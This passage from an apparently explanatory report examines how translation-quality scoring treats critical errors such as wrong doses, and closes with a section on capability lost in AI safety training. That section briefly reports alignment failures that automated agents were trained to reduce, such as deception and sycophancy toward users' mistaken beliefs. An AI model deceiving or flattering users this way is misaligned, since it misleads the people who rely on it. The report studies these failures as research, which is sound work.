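Suppose one of the German systems had made ten additional errors as dangerous as the wrong dose. At 5 points each, they would add 0.035 to its mean penalty over 1,418 segments. The machine systems' penalties ranged from 2.02 to 2.99, so the ten errors would lower a system by at most one place in the ranking. At 100 points each, they would add 0.71, and the best machine system would drop to sixth of seven. If the next sample contained no such errors, it would return to first. A researcher who wants a reliable ranking has good reason to avoid a weight that makes the results this unstable.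 But the instability also shows that the sample is too small to measure how often dangerous errors occur, which matters to anyone concerned about patients.

The 2024 paper *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* compared four sets of severity weights, in which a critical error counted 9 to 25 times as much as a minor one. It chose weights of 1, 5 and 10, from minor to critical, because that set produced the most stable rankings.

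Showing that critical errors are rare also takes more annotation than ranking systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 ratings per system would come very close to their full ranking for English–German, and 3,720 for Chinese–English. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that critical errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 segments takes about 30,000 segments with no critical errors. Annotation costs roughly one dollar per segment with three annotators, according to MQM's guidelines, so the test would cost about $30,000 for each version of a system. This is one reason researchers hope to detect critical errors automatically.

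Freitag and colleagues had a fair reason to drop the Critical level. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, explains that the same error may be critical in one translation project and minor in another. A news test set has no particular reader or purpose, so annotators would have had to guess at each error's consequences. But anyone who claims that a system is safe for translating medicine leaflets knows the intended reader and purpose, and can define critical errors accordingly.

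The missing severity level is also hard to restore afterwards. Freitag and colleagues published all their annotations so that others could apply different weights, and anyone who thinks a major error deserves 10 points can recalculate the scores. But nobody can give a wrong dose its own weight, because it has the same label as every other major error. Annotation instructions printed in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define a major error broadly, as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or decreases its usability.

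Newer schemes also merge severe errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) has a scale from 1 to 5 but describes levels 4 and 5 together as "Major/Critical Errors". According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), WMT's guidelines describe four grades, but the top two, a distortion that misleads the reader and a substantial distortion that leaves the translation unfaithful, both count as Major. Even the four grades measure how far a translation departs from the source text more than how dangerous the error is. A garbled sentence could get the top grade and harm nobody, because readers can see that something is wrong with it.

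### Two translations under six sets of rules

Two translations of the same long document illustrate the effect of the weights. Translation A has 40 minor errors, while Translation B has 10 minor errors and one critical error, a wrong dose. All error types have equal weight, and the errors are spread out enough that no score reaches a lower limit.

Under the weights from Freitag and colleagues, which WMT also generally used for its MQM annotation in 2025, the wrong dose counts as a major error, so B loses 15 points and A loses 40. WMT (2026) uses weights of 2.5 and 10 to convert the errors that automatic tools find into scores out of 100, and it has no Critical level either. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), which explains how the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation marks contractors' work, gives multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500 for minor, major and critical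 errors. The oldest set comes from an earlier MQM recommendation, which Freitag and colleagues cite in their appendix, and gives a critical error 100 times the weight of a minor one.

| Rules | Minor | Major | Critical | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues; WMT 2025 | 1 | 5 | counts as Major | 40 | 15 | B |
| WMT 2026 | 2.5 | 10 | counts as Major | 100 | 35 | B |
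| MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 35 | B |
| European Parliament | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| Earlier MQM recommendation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 110 | A |
| Automatic fail | any | any | fails the text | depends on threshold | fails | A, if it passes |

B has 30 fewer minor errors than A, so the result depends on whether one critical error is worse than 30 minor ones. One critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones under MQM's default weights and exactly 30 under the Parliament's. Under an automatic-fail rule, no reduction in awkward phrasing can make up for a wrong dose.

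Neither translation is better for every purpose. A professional editor might prefer B, which needs 11 corrections instead of 40, as long as the editor notices the wrong dose. A patient who can't read the German original would be much safer with A. Weights for error types can also change which translation scores better. If all the minor errors are stylistic and the evaluator doubles the weight of inaccuracy, B's penalty under the MQM default rises from 35 to 60, giving A the better score.

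Lower limits on scores create another problem. WMT's 2026 conversion scores each segment separately, with a minimum of zero. If all 40 of A's minor errors were in one segment, that segment would score 0. A segment whose only error was the wrong dose would score 90, the same as one with four awkward phrases. *LQM* (2026) also has a minimum of zero, but it uses MQM's default weights and divides by length, so one critical error gives any sentence of 25 words or fewer a score of zero, and further errors in that sentence don't change the score.

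Sample length also has a large effect on the Parliament's marks. The directorate divides penalties by the number of characters in the sample, and counts any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as 1,500. With a type weight of 1, a critical error takes all 100 points off a 1,500-character sample, but only 10 off a 15,000-character one.

### How much error readers tolerate in longer texts

Dividing by length assumes that someone who accepts 5 minor errors in 1,000 words will accept 50 in 10,000. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, tested this assumption by asking quality managers at three large companies that buy translations how many minor errors they would accept in texts of various lengths up to 20 pages. They told the managers to answer from professional judgement without calculating.

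Tolerance grew more slowly than length. One company accepted 2 errors in 2 pages and 5 errors in 5 pages, but only 7 in 10 pages and 8 in 20. Gladkoff and colleagues describe the pattern with a logarithmic curve:

E(x) = a × ln(1 + b × x)

Here E(x) is the number of penalty points a client will accept in a text of x words, and the constants a and b are calculated from the client's answers. For a client who accepts 2 points in 250 words and 5 points in 1,000 words, a is 3.688 and b is 0.00288. The curve then allows about 8.4 points in 3,000 words, whereas a proportional limit of 5 points per 1,000 words allows 15.

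The evidence is thin because the paper reports how well the curve fits for only one company, from seven answers. The curve explains 94% of the variation in those answers, while a straight line forced to start at zero explains only 4%. Starting the line at zero is reasonable, because an empty text has no errors, but it exaggerates the curve's advantage. An ordinary regression line through the same seven points explains about 78%.

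The study also provides the least evidence about the most dangerous errors. Gladkoff and colleagues deliberately concentrated on minor errors because major and critical ones are "too infrequent for reliable statistical analysis" and affect readers differently. They suggest that fixed whole-number limits may suit the rarer errors better than a smooth curve. One client told them that a single major mistranslation fails a one-page sample, and that three or four would fail seven pages.

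Still, the curve would make it harder for a text with the wrong dose to pass. If a critical error costs 25 points, a rule that allows 5 points per 1,000 words lets a text of 5,000 words pass with one such error. The logarithmic curve allows only about 10 points at that length and doesn't reach 25 until about 305,000 words. That last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the lengths in the survey, but it means that a critical error in a document of ordinary length would be much like an automatic fail.

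### Critical errors that cluster

In real translations, critical errors can be concentrated in a few passages. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Each model translated ten passages of about 215 words from a theoretical work, *On Mixtures*, and ten from a book of drug recipes that had never appeared in English, giving 60 English translations. Experts marked the errors using MQM's default severity weights.

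The theoretical passages had a mean score of 95.2 and the drug recipes 79.9. Most of the gap came from two recipe passages full of rare ingredient names, which all three models translated badly and which had a mean score of 33.8. GPT-5 made 13 critical errors in one of them and scored zero. The other eight recipe passages had a mean of 91.4, close to that of the theoretical passages. Averaging also hid how widely GPT-5's quality varied. It had the lowest mean on the recipes but the largest share of translations in the top band, 40%.

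Zainaldin and colleagues failed any translation that scored below 87. A translation of a 215-word passage with one critical error and no other faults scores about 88 and passes, so they also calculated pass rates with an automatic fail for any critical error. The pass rate fell from 96.7% to 86.7% for the theoretical work and from 63.3% to 43.3% for the recipes. They recommend the stricter rule for readers who can't check the Greek, and consider the looser one better suited to experts who can spot and correct an isolated error.

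The gap didn't disappear when the team set aside the three hardest recipe passages. The remaining recipes had a mean score of 93.1, only 2.1 points below the theoretical work, but more than twice its rate of critical errors (8 in 21 translations, compared with 5 in 30). Chance could explain a difference between such small counts, and the team chose which passages to set aside after seeing the results. The clustering is much clearer, since those three passages contained 49 of the 57 critical errors in the recipes.

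Clustering can also distort comparisons between groups of people. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct machine translations of research abstracts. The texts that subject specialists corrected had a mean score of 87.2, while those that translators and linguists corrected had a mean of 77.9. All the critical errors in the corrected texts were in one text, corrected by a member of the second group. Minder and colleagues warn that the problem may lie with that person and not with translators in general, which readers couldn't tell from the two means alone.

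### When annotators disagree

All these scores depend on the annotators' judgement, which varies. In the Chinese–English data from Freitag and colleagues, the six professionals had similar workloads, but the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50.

Published figures for agreement between annotators depend heavily on the measure. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) calculated a Cohen's kappa of 0.208 for the English–German annotations of the 2020 texts. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *MQM-APE* (2024) reports pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which it attributes to Freitag and colleagues. None of these figures isolates disagreement about severity, because annotators can also disagree about whether there is an error at all, which words it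 covers or what type it is.

Two studies from 2026 look at severity more directly. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people agree more about major errors than about minor ones. That is encouraging, because major errors, such as a missed dose, matter more. However, agreement on rare types of error was extremely low for every combination of human and machine annotators, so they could easily disagree about a dangerous error of an unusual type.

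*Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that noticing an error and grading it correctly are partly separate skills. It compared how many known major errors evaluators found with how many they also graded as major. Trained experts and language models both often found a major error but graded it as less severe. This is a more serious problem than random disagreement, which averages out as annotators are added. If most annotators underrate serious errors, the average score will be too favourable however many take part.

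Lommel and colleagues reply that low agreement on short passages comes from the ambiguity of language, not from a defect in the method or the annotators. They argue that competent linguists will read the same sentence differently. They trust scores for whole samples, because trained annotators agree better over larger samples, and consider scores for single segments meaningless. This is a good defence of the total score, but two annotators can give a leaflet the same total while disagreeing about which sentence is dangerous.

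Disagreement is therefore a reason to report the number of errors at each severity level beside any weighted score. Suppose one annotator grades B's wrong dose as critical and another grades it as major. Under MQM's default weights, B's penalty is 35 with the first grade and 15 with the second. The average is 25, the same penalty that a translation with 25 awkward phrases could receive. If the report instead lists "10 minor errors and one that annotators graded as major or critical", readers can check the disputed error and apply their own weights.

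An automatic fail makes the disagreement more important, because a single disputed label can decide whether a whole text passes. To address this, the Galen team had at least two experts review every translation and discuss their differences until they agreed on every error. The team published the number of critical errors beside the mean scores, so readers can see that 57 of the 62 came from the drug recipes. But it reported only the agreed grades, so readers can't tell how many of the 62 were disputed before the discussion.

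## Tests of whether automatic translation scores notice critical errors

Having people check translations costs about a dollar a segment, and few developers can afford to check the tens of thousands of segments that a claim about rare errors requires. Automatic scores are much cheaper, but they only help if they drop when one dangerous word appears in an otherwise good sentence. Some researchers have tested this on real machine translations in which people marked the critical errors. Others have inserted errors into good translations, which is easier but makes the scores look much better at detecting errors.

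### Real errors in Wikipedia comments

WMT held its first competition in detecting critical errors in 2021. As Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021) explain in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, the organisers collected about 10,000 English sentences from Wikipedia comments and translated them by machine into Czech, German, Japanese and Chinese. Entrants' tools had to decide whether each translation contained at least one critical error, using only the source and the translation. The organisers counted five kinds of error:

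- **Toxicity:** the translation adds, drops or changes hate, violence or profanity.
- **Health or safety:** the translation could put the reader at risk.
- **Names:** a person, place or organisation disappears or becomes unrecognisable.
- **Sentiment or negation:** the meaning reverses or shifts, as when "possibly" becomes "with certainty".
- **Numbers:** a number, date, time or unit is wrong or missing.

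Three professional translators marked each sentence, and it counted as having a critical error if at least two of them found one, even if they disagreed about which words were wrong. The translators ignored every other kind of mistake, including critical errors outside the five categories. The organisers also removed sentences that most of the translators considered unintelligible in English or too full of errors to annotate. For Chinese, this removed about 11% of the original sentences, so the test left out some of the worst translations.

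Between 9% and 28% of the remaining training sentences contained a critical error, depending on the language. With so few errors, accuracy is a misleading measure. A tool that never flags anything is right about 91% of the Japanese sentences. The organisers therefore ranked entrants by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

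TP is the number of errors the tool flags, FN the number of errors it misses, FP the number of good sentences it flags by mistake, and TN the number of good sentences it leaves alone. A perfect tool scores 1. Random flagging scores about 0, and a tool that never flags anything scores 0 by convention.

Suppose 90 of 1,000 sentences contain errors, and a tool flags 90 sentences, of which 34 contain errors. It has missed 56 errors and raised 56 false alarms, so its accuracy is 88.8%, lower than the 91% of a tool that flags nothing. Its MCC is 0.32 because it finds far more errors than chance would. The best entrant for Japanese had about the same MCC.

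| Target language | Training sentences with a critical error | Organisers' baseline (MCC) | Best entrant (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28% | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Czech | 17% | 0.388 | 0.511 |
| Chinese | 16% | 0.187 | 0.353 |
| Japanese | 9% | 0.214 | 0.318 |

Specia and colleagues call the results promising, especially for Czech and German, and report that the models detect errors with an F1 score of around 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, and recall, the share of sentences with errors that the models flag. But two columns in the detailed results appear to be swapped. When errors are a minority, a high F1 on sentences with errors implies an even higher F1 on error-free sentences, yet the published figures show a lower one. The 0.9 fits the error-free sentences. For sentences with errors, the best F1 scores seem to run from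 0.38 for Japanese to 0.67 for German.

These entrants had thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Most translation scores are not trained to find critical errors, so other researchers examined how such errors affect an ordinary quality score.

### One wrong digit

The neural metric COMET was an obvious one to test because it agreed with human ratings much better than BLEU did. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for kinds of error that COMET barely penalises by using it to select translations. A translation model produced 100 candidates for each sentence, and the researchers picked the one with the highest average COMET score when compared with the others. Errors that COMET barely penalises should turn up more often in translations selected this way.

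Wrong numbers turned up more often in translations chosen with COMET than in those chosen with BLEU. In one example, the translation chosen with COMET gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatched numbers by hand in translations between German and English. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of numbers in translations chosen with BLEU, 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM scores.

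They then measured the penalty directly by making small changes to a translation and scoring it against two human translations. Replacing one digit lowered the 2020 version's score by an average of 0.041 for German to English and 0.019 for English to German. Replacing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.410 and 0.295, or 10 to 15 times as much. A misspelt noun is usually harmless because readers can see what it should be, but a wrong digit doesn't look like a mistake.

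Such small penalties are hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary differences in wording. When the researchers used the 100 machine-made candidates for comparison instead of the human translations, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average. Swapping one good human translation for another moved it by 0.111, up or down. A user therefore can't tell from a single sentence's score whether the translator chose different words or got the year wrong.

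Later work showed that COMET does lower its score for most critical errors, if only slightly. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) used pairs of translations that were identical except for a single error added to one copy. When the error was critical, COMET scored the copy without it higher 95.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% for BLEU. This fits the earlier results, because the comparison tests only whether the score falls, not how far. Even a tiny penalty is enough to rank the two copies correctly, but a live translation service has no undamaged copy to compare.

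Training COMET on more damaged sentences did not solve the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained it with about 61,000 additional examples that contained wrong numbers and names. The new version chose fewer wrong numbers, but still more than simpler metrics that match words or characters. Glushkova and colleagues found that adding artificial errors to COMET's training left its accuracy on critical errors almost unchanged, at 95.5%. Giving the model information about which words differed from the human translation raised the figure to 96.5%.

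### Errors that a tool has been trained to find

WMT changed its critical error competition in 2022 to test whether ordinary quality scores react to dangerous errors. The organisers used software to insert errors into about 5% of the translations in a collection of news articles, instead of looking for real errors. The software added or deleted text, swapped names, changed numbers and, in the English translations, reversed meanings. In one example, the altered translation said that indigenous peoples make up 0.7% of the global population instead of 5%.

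*Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) reports results for two groups of tools. One group was trained only on human ratings of translation quality, as ordinary scoring tools are. The other could also be trained on sentences that the same software had damaged.

| Tool | Training | English–German (MCC) | Portuguese–English (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
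| COMET-QE (baseline) | quality ratings | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| Best entrant | quality ratings | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| Baseline | damaged sentences | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| Best entrant | damaged sentences | 0.964 | 0.984 |

COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation, had been among the best quality estimation metrics of the previous year, but it missed most of the planted errors. On the development data, the organisers flagged as many of its lowest-scoring sentences as there were planted errors. This caught 16% of the errors in the German set and 12% in the Portuguese set, while random flagging would have caught about 5%. The method makes the task easier for every tool than it would be in real use, where nobody knows in advance how many errors a batch of translations contains.

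The best entrant trained on ratings did much better, so a general quality score can detect such errors. But the near-perfect results in the other group are weak evidence of performance on real translations. Zerva and colleagues explain that errors inserted by software follow patterns that a model can learn from enough examples. A model that has learned one program's patterns may still miss the mistakes that translation systems make. Zerva and colleagues consider the group trained only on ratings the more realistic test.

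The same caution applies to the best-known improvement on COMET. *XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) gives each translation a score and also marks the faulty words as minor, major or critical errors. Its two versions have 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Because human annotations contain so few critical errors, the researchers added artificial ones to the training data, mainly sentences that were unrelated to the source or repeated a phrase over and over. They also included the damaged translations that Glushkova and colleagues used as a test.

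Guerreiro and colleagues tested how xCOMET handled small but serious errors by using the WMT software to add them to English translations in which xCOMET had found no errors. In translations from Chinese, reversed negations and wrong numbers and names lowered the larger version's score by a median of about 20 points out of 100. That version found nothing wrong in 0.2% of the translations with a negation error, 2.9% of those with a wrong number and 6.9% of those with a wrong name. It missed 17% of the passages in which the software had replaced some words with plausible alternatives, while the smaller version missed 5%.

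This is a large improvement over a penalty of a few hundredths of a point, although the two metrics use different scales. The test was also easier than real use, because xCOMET had trained on similar errors and had marked every sentence as error-free before it was corrupted.

Averaging can still hide critical errors. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, which are translations that have little or nothing to do with the source, and cite a study that found only five in more than 100,000 translations by a Microsoft system. If each had lost all 100 points, the mean would have fallen by about 0.005. Scores that are sensitive to critical errors are therefore most useful for finding individual sentences someone should read.

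### Language models as error detectors

Researchers at the University of Bonn have tested language models by asking them whether English–German translations contain a critical error. The translations came from three datasets. WMT's 2021 data has real errors marked by people, and its 2022 data has planted ones. The newer SynCED-EnDe 2025 combines artificial errors with manual checking, and exactly half of its sentences contain an error.

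*How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 0.35 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, which matters to hospitals and law firms that can't send confidential text to an outside company. The smallest models mostly missed wrong numbers and names, the same errors that COMET penalised too lightly. Further training helped the larger of the five considerably. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested models with up to 120 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and compared them with older networks such as XLM-R-large that read text but don't generate it.

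| Model | WMT 2021, real errors (MCC) | WMT 2022, planted errors (MCC) | SynCED-EnDe 2025 (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, further trained | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| XLM-R-large | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, further trained | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The 2026 paper concludes that larger models and better training consistently improve detection and beat the older networks. That holds for GPT-4o-mini after training on about 170,000 examples from the three sources. But models given instructions and at most a few examples beat XLM-R-large only on SynCED-EnDe. They did worse on both WMT sets, even with tuned wording in the instructions or a majority vote of three answers.

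The result on real errors is the most important and the weakest. Judging by its F1 scores, the trained GPT-4o-mini found about 195 of the 300 errors in the 2021 data and raised about 105 false alarms. Its MCC of 0.51 is slightly below the 0.546 that the best entrant achieved for German in 2021, on a different 1,000 sentences from the same collection. The labels may explain some of the shortfall. If only one of the three translators spotted a genuine error, flagging that sentence counts as a false alarm. Chopra and colleagues also suggest that the 2021 errors are subtler, and that SynCED-EnDe has clearer examples and less doubtful labels.

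GPT-4o failed differently on the planted errors. Judging by its F1 scores, it caught nearly all 951, but about two-thirds of the sentences it flagged had no planted error. A few of these may have had real mistakes that the organisers never labelled. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may well do better. Relying on one would still require results on real errors, since a model can score 0.95 on artificial errors and 0.33 on real ones.

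### Where the error is and how bad it is

An editor can't tell from a yes-or-no answer which words to fix. WMT's 2025 competition had a separate task in which tools marked the faulty words in each translation and graded each error as minor or major. Lavie and colleagues report that tools still struggled with all parts of this task, with large gaps between their performance and people's, and that results varied widely between languages.

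The scoring rules also made the results less informative about dangerous errors. They had no critical severity level, and a tool that found an error but gave it the wrong severity received half credit. The score was an F1 calculated over characters, so long errors counted more than short ones. Suppose a translation has an awkward phrase of 30 characters and gives a dose as "two" instead of "twelve". A tool that marks the awkward phrase but misses the wrong dose has found 30 of the 33 faulty characters, a recall of 91%.

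The simpler metrics that beat language models at scoring single segments that year, such as chrF and BERTScore, need a human translation to compare the output with. A live service has no such translation, so it can't use the tools that did best on the task it most needs. The organisers deliberately chose texts that were hard to translate, and had people annotate only those on which the systems' translations differed most. This helps to separate good tools from bad ones, but may make the tools look worse than they would on everyday text.

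Other research teams found in further tests that scores could be too high for fluent text unrelated to the source. This is the most worrying kind of scoring error, because a reader who can't understand the source can judge the translation only by its fluency.

### Finding translations that need no correction

For 2026, WMT asked tools to find the translations that people could publish without checking. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free only if the human annotators gave it a score of at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. If the score were the only condition, an otherwise good translation with one wrong number could qualify with a 90. The score requirement excludes a translation that seemed poor overall even though the annotator didn't mark any particular words.

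The definition is strict and covers style, register and local conventions, as well as failure to follow any instructions that came with the text. Each segment contains several sentences, so it has more chances to fail. The tools are given no human translation, and the organisers rank them by MCC because they expect the two classes to differ in size.

One baseline, "always-negative", labels every segment as containing errors. It would block every dangerous translation, but also every good one. If 70% of segments contain errors, it is 70% accurate, though its MCC is 0 by convention. Like a chatbot that refuses every request, it shows why safety alone is a poor measure of a filter. An entrant has to approve some good translations without approving too many bad ones.

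The official result will still leave out how bad the mistakes are. If a tool approves 1,000 segments with a precision of 98%, 20 of them are faulty, and those might contain 20 misplaced commas or 20 wrong doses. A tool that missed the commas and a tool that missed the doses would have the same precision and, all else being equal, the same MCC. The task description was last updated in July 2026, before the results, which were due at the conference in Budapest that October.

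### When almost every alarm is false

All these tests contain far more critical errors than most users would encounter. Suppose a hospital translates 100,000 sentences and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, contain a critical error. It has a very good detector that flags 90% of the sentences with a critical error (its recall) and correctly leaves alone 95% of the sentences without one (its specificity).

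The detector finds 90 of the 100 errors. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 good sentences, which is 4,995 false alarms. Its precision is therefore

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

A reviewer would have to read about 56 flagged sentences to find one critical error. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms, which requires a specificity of 99.91%.

The same detector looks excellent in a test with more errors:

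| Sentences with a critical error | Similar to | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 95% | 0.85 |
| 28% | WMT 2021, German | 88% | 0.84 |
| 9% | WMT 2021, Japanese | 64% | 0.73 |
| 5% | WMT 2022 | 49% | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | the hospital example | 1.8% | 0.12 |

Despite its low precision, the detector would considerably improve safety for a hospital that can manage the reading. Reviewers would read 5,085 sentences instead of 100,000 and still find 90% of the critical errors. Among the sentences the detector doesn't flag, the rate of critical errors would be about 1 in 9,500, compared with 1 in 1,000 across all sentences.

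The detector is much worse at measuring how common critical errors are. It flags 5.1% of sentences, about 50 times the true error rate. In principle, an evaluator who knows the recall and specificity can correct for this:

error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here the false alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. With the hospital's figures, the formula gives (0.05085 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.001, which is correct. But the result depends on a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If the true specificity were 94.9% and the evaluator assumed 95%, the estimate would more than double.

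The competitions can't supply figures that precise for a hospital. The organisers planted the errors in WMT's 2022 data, so they chose the 5% rate themselves. The 2021 rates of 9% to 28% came from real translations, but of comments that the organisers expected to contain many insults and names. Neither dataset shows how often a translated medicine leaflet would contain a wrong dose. Recall and specificity may also differ on other texts, as GPT-4o-mini's very different results on planted and real errors suggest.

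Comparing two versions of a system is even harder. Suppose a change doubles the hospital's critical error rate to 2 in 1,000, and an evaluator runs the detector on a separate sample of 100,000 sentences from each version. The expected number of flags rises by 85, from 5,085 to 5,170. This is less than the standard deviation of the difference, about 99, so the evaluator would usually miss the doubling. A person who found every error would expect to count 100 before the change and 200 after it, a clear difference.

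Testing both versions on the same sentences would remove some of the random variation, but it would not correct for a change in the detector's false alarm rate. If the new version wrote in a slightly different style and the detector's specificity fell from 95% to 94.9%, there would be about 100 more false alarms. That increase would be larger than the one from doubling the number of critical errors, even though no translation had become more dangerous.

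## Experiments comparing models before and after safety training

Because dangerous errors are hard to count, most measurements of the alignment tax rely on benchmark scores. The results range from a loss of 50 points on one test to gains on every test, partly because training methods differ and partly because researchers average different scores.

### The first measurements

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported the best-known early example of an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by alignment training. They used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but scores fell on four public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests common sense; and a French-to-English translation test from WMT 2015.

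To recover the losses, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text (its pretraining data) into the RLHF stage. This reduced the losses on all four benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the new model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model worked less well. It never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it lowered the reward that training was meant to raise.

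Ouyang and colleagues reported a score for each benchmark, so readers could see which scores dropped. But they measured translation with BLEU, which doesn't show whether the new errors were clumsy or dangerous.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported no alignment tax in larger models. RLHF considerably lowered small models' average scores across several benchmarks, but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompts contained no worked examples. The results for individual benchmarks showed that even the large models got worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

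The loss of capability from safety training reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training made these models refuse harmful requests again but lowered their average accuracy on mathematics and science problems. Training on curt refusals lowered accuracy more than training on safe answers that included some reasoning. The size of the loss therefore depends on the safety data, and a result for one dataset is weak evidence about another.

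### An average gain with eight losses

Some researchers combine safety and ability in one number. Sun and colleagues did so when they tested orthogonal gradient projection, their method of protecting separate abilities during safety training. At each step, training computes a gradient g, the direction in which to adjust the model. The method also computes gradients for small sets of general questions and turns them into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on. It then removes the part of g that lies along any of them:

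new gradient = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

To a first approximation, the adjusted step doesn't change the model's performance on the protected sets. The team tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One kind of safety training had two stages: imitating good answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the six tests that don't directly measure safety:

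| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest answers) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly worded text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
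| Mean | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

By the usual formula, the method reduced the tax from 5.1 points to 1.9. Most of the recovery was in instruction following, while the loss on MMLU rose from 1.4 points to 2.9. The result is good overall, and readers can judge it for themselves from the separate scores.

The abstract instead reports an "average performance gain" that rose from 33.98% to 42.74%. This is the mean percentage change on ten tests, four of which measure safety. The score on WildChat, one of the safety tests, rose from 16.0 to 63.6, a gain of 297.5% that accounts for almost 30 of the 42.74 points. SimpleQA accounts for most of the difference between the two training methods. Its starting score was so low that a recovery of 2.5 points adds 7.5 points to the average gain.

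The same average can be positive even when a model has become much worse. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues applied the two-stage training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Eight of the model's ten scores fell. Its score for following instructions dropped from 67.3 to 16.8, and its GPQA score fell by more than half. The average gain was still 15.58% because the WildChat score rose fivefold. The researchers warn readers not to draw conclusions from the aggregate alone.

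Gradient projection also protects only what the researchers choose to protect. When they used DPO alone and protected only truthfulness, the SimpleQA score recovered from 1.6 to 3.2, near the original 3.3, but the instruction-following score fell from 63.2 to 61.7. A developer who leaves medical dosing out of the protected sets has no particular reason to expect the method to preserve it.

### What "largely preserving" meant

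*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could find training methods that reduce alignment failures "while largely preserving general capability". The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They trained open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes at a time and kept whatever improved the safety scores.

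A method also had to pass a check on 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 IFEval prompts. It failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's interval. With so few questions the intervals are wide, so a method could pass even if the model lost up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

The separate results show substantial losses on IFEval, where scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12.0 points. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten, and mathematics scores did so for seven, although one method lost 10 points in mathematics. Each IFEval loss on its own is within the margin of error. But if the true effect were zero and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results are not fully independent, since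 the methods faced the same prompts and some started from the same model, but chance is still a poor explanation for losses in all ten.

A paired comparison would have been a stricter check without requiring more testing. If a fifth of the 200 IFEval results changed between the two versions, a net loss of about 6 points would be statistically significant. The search adds another bias, because a method near the limit is more likely to be selected if its capability scores are high by chance.

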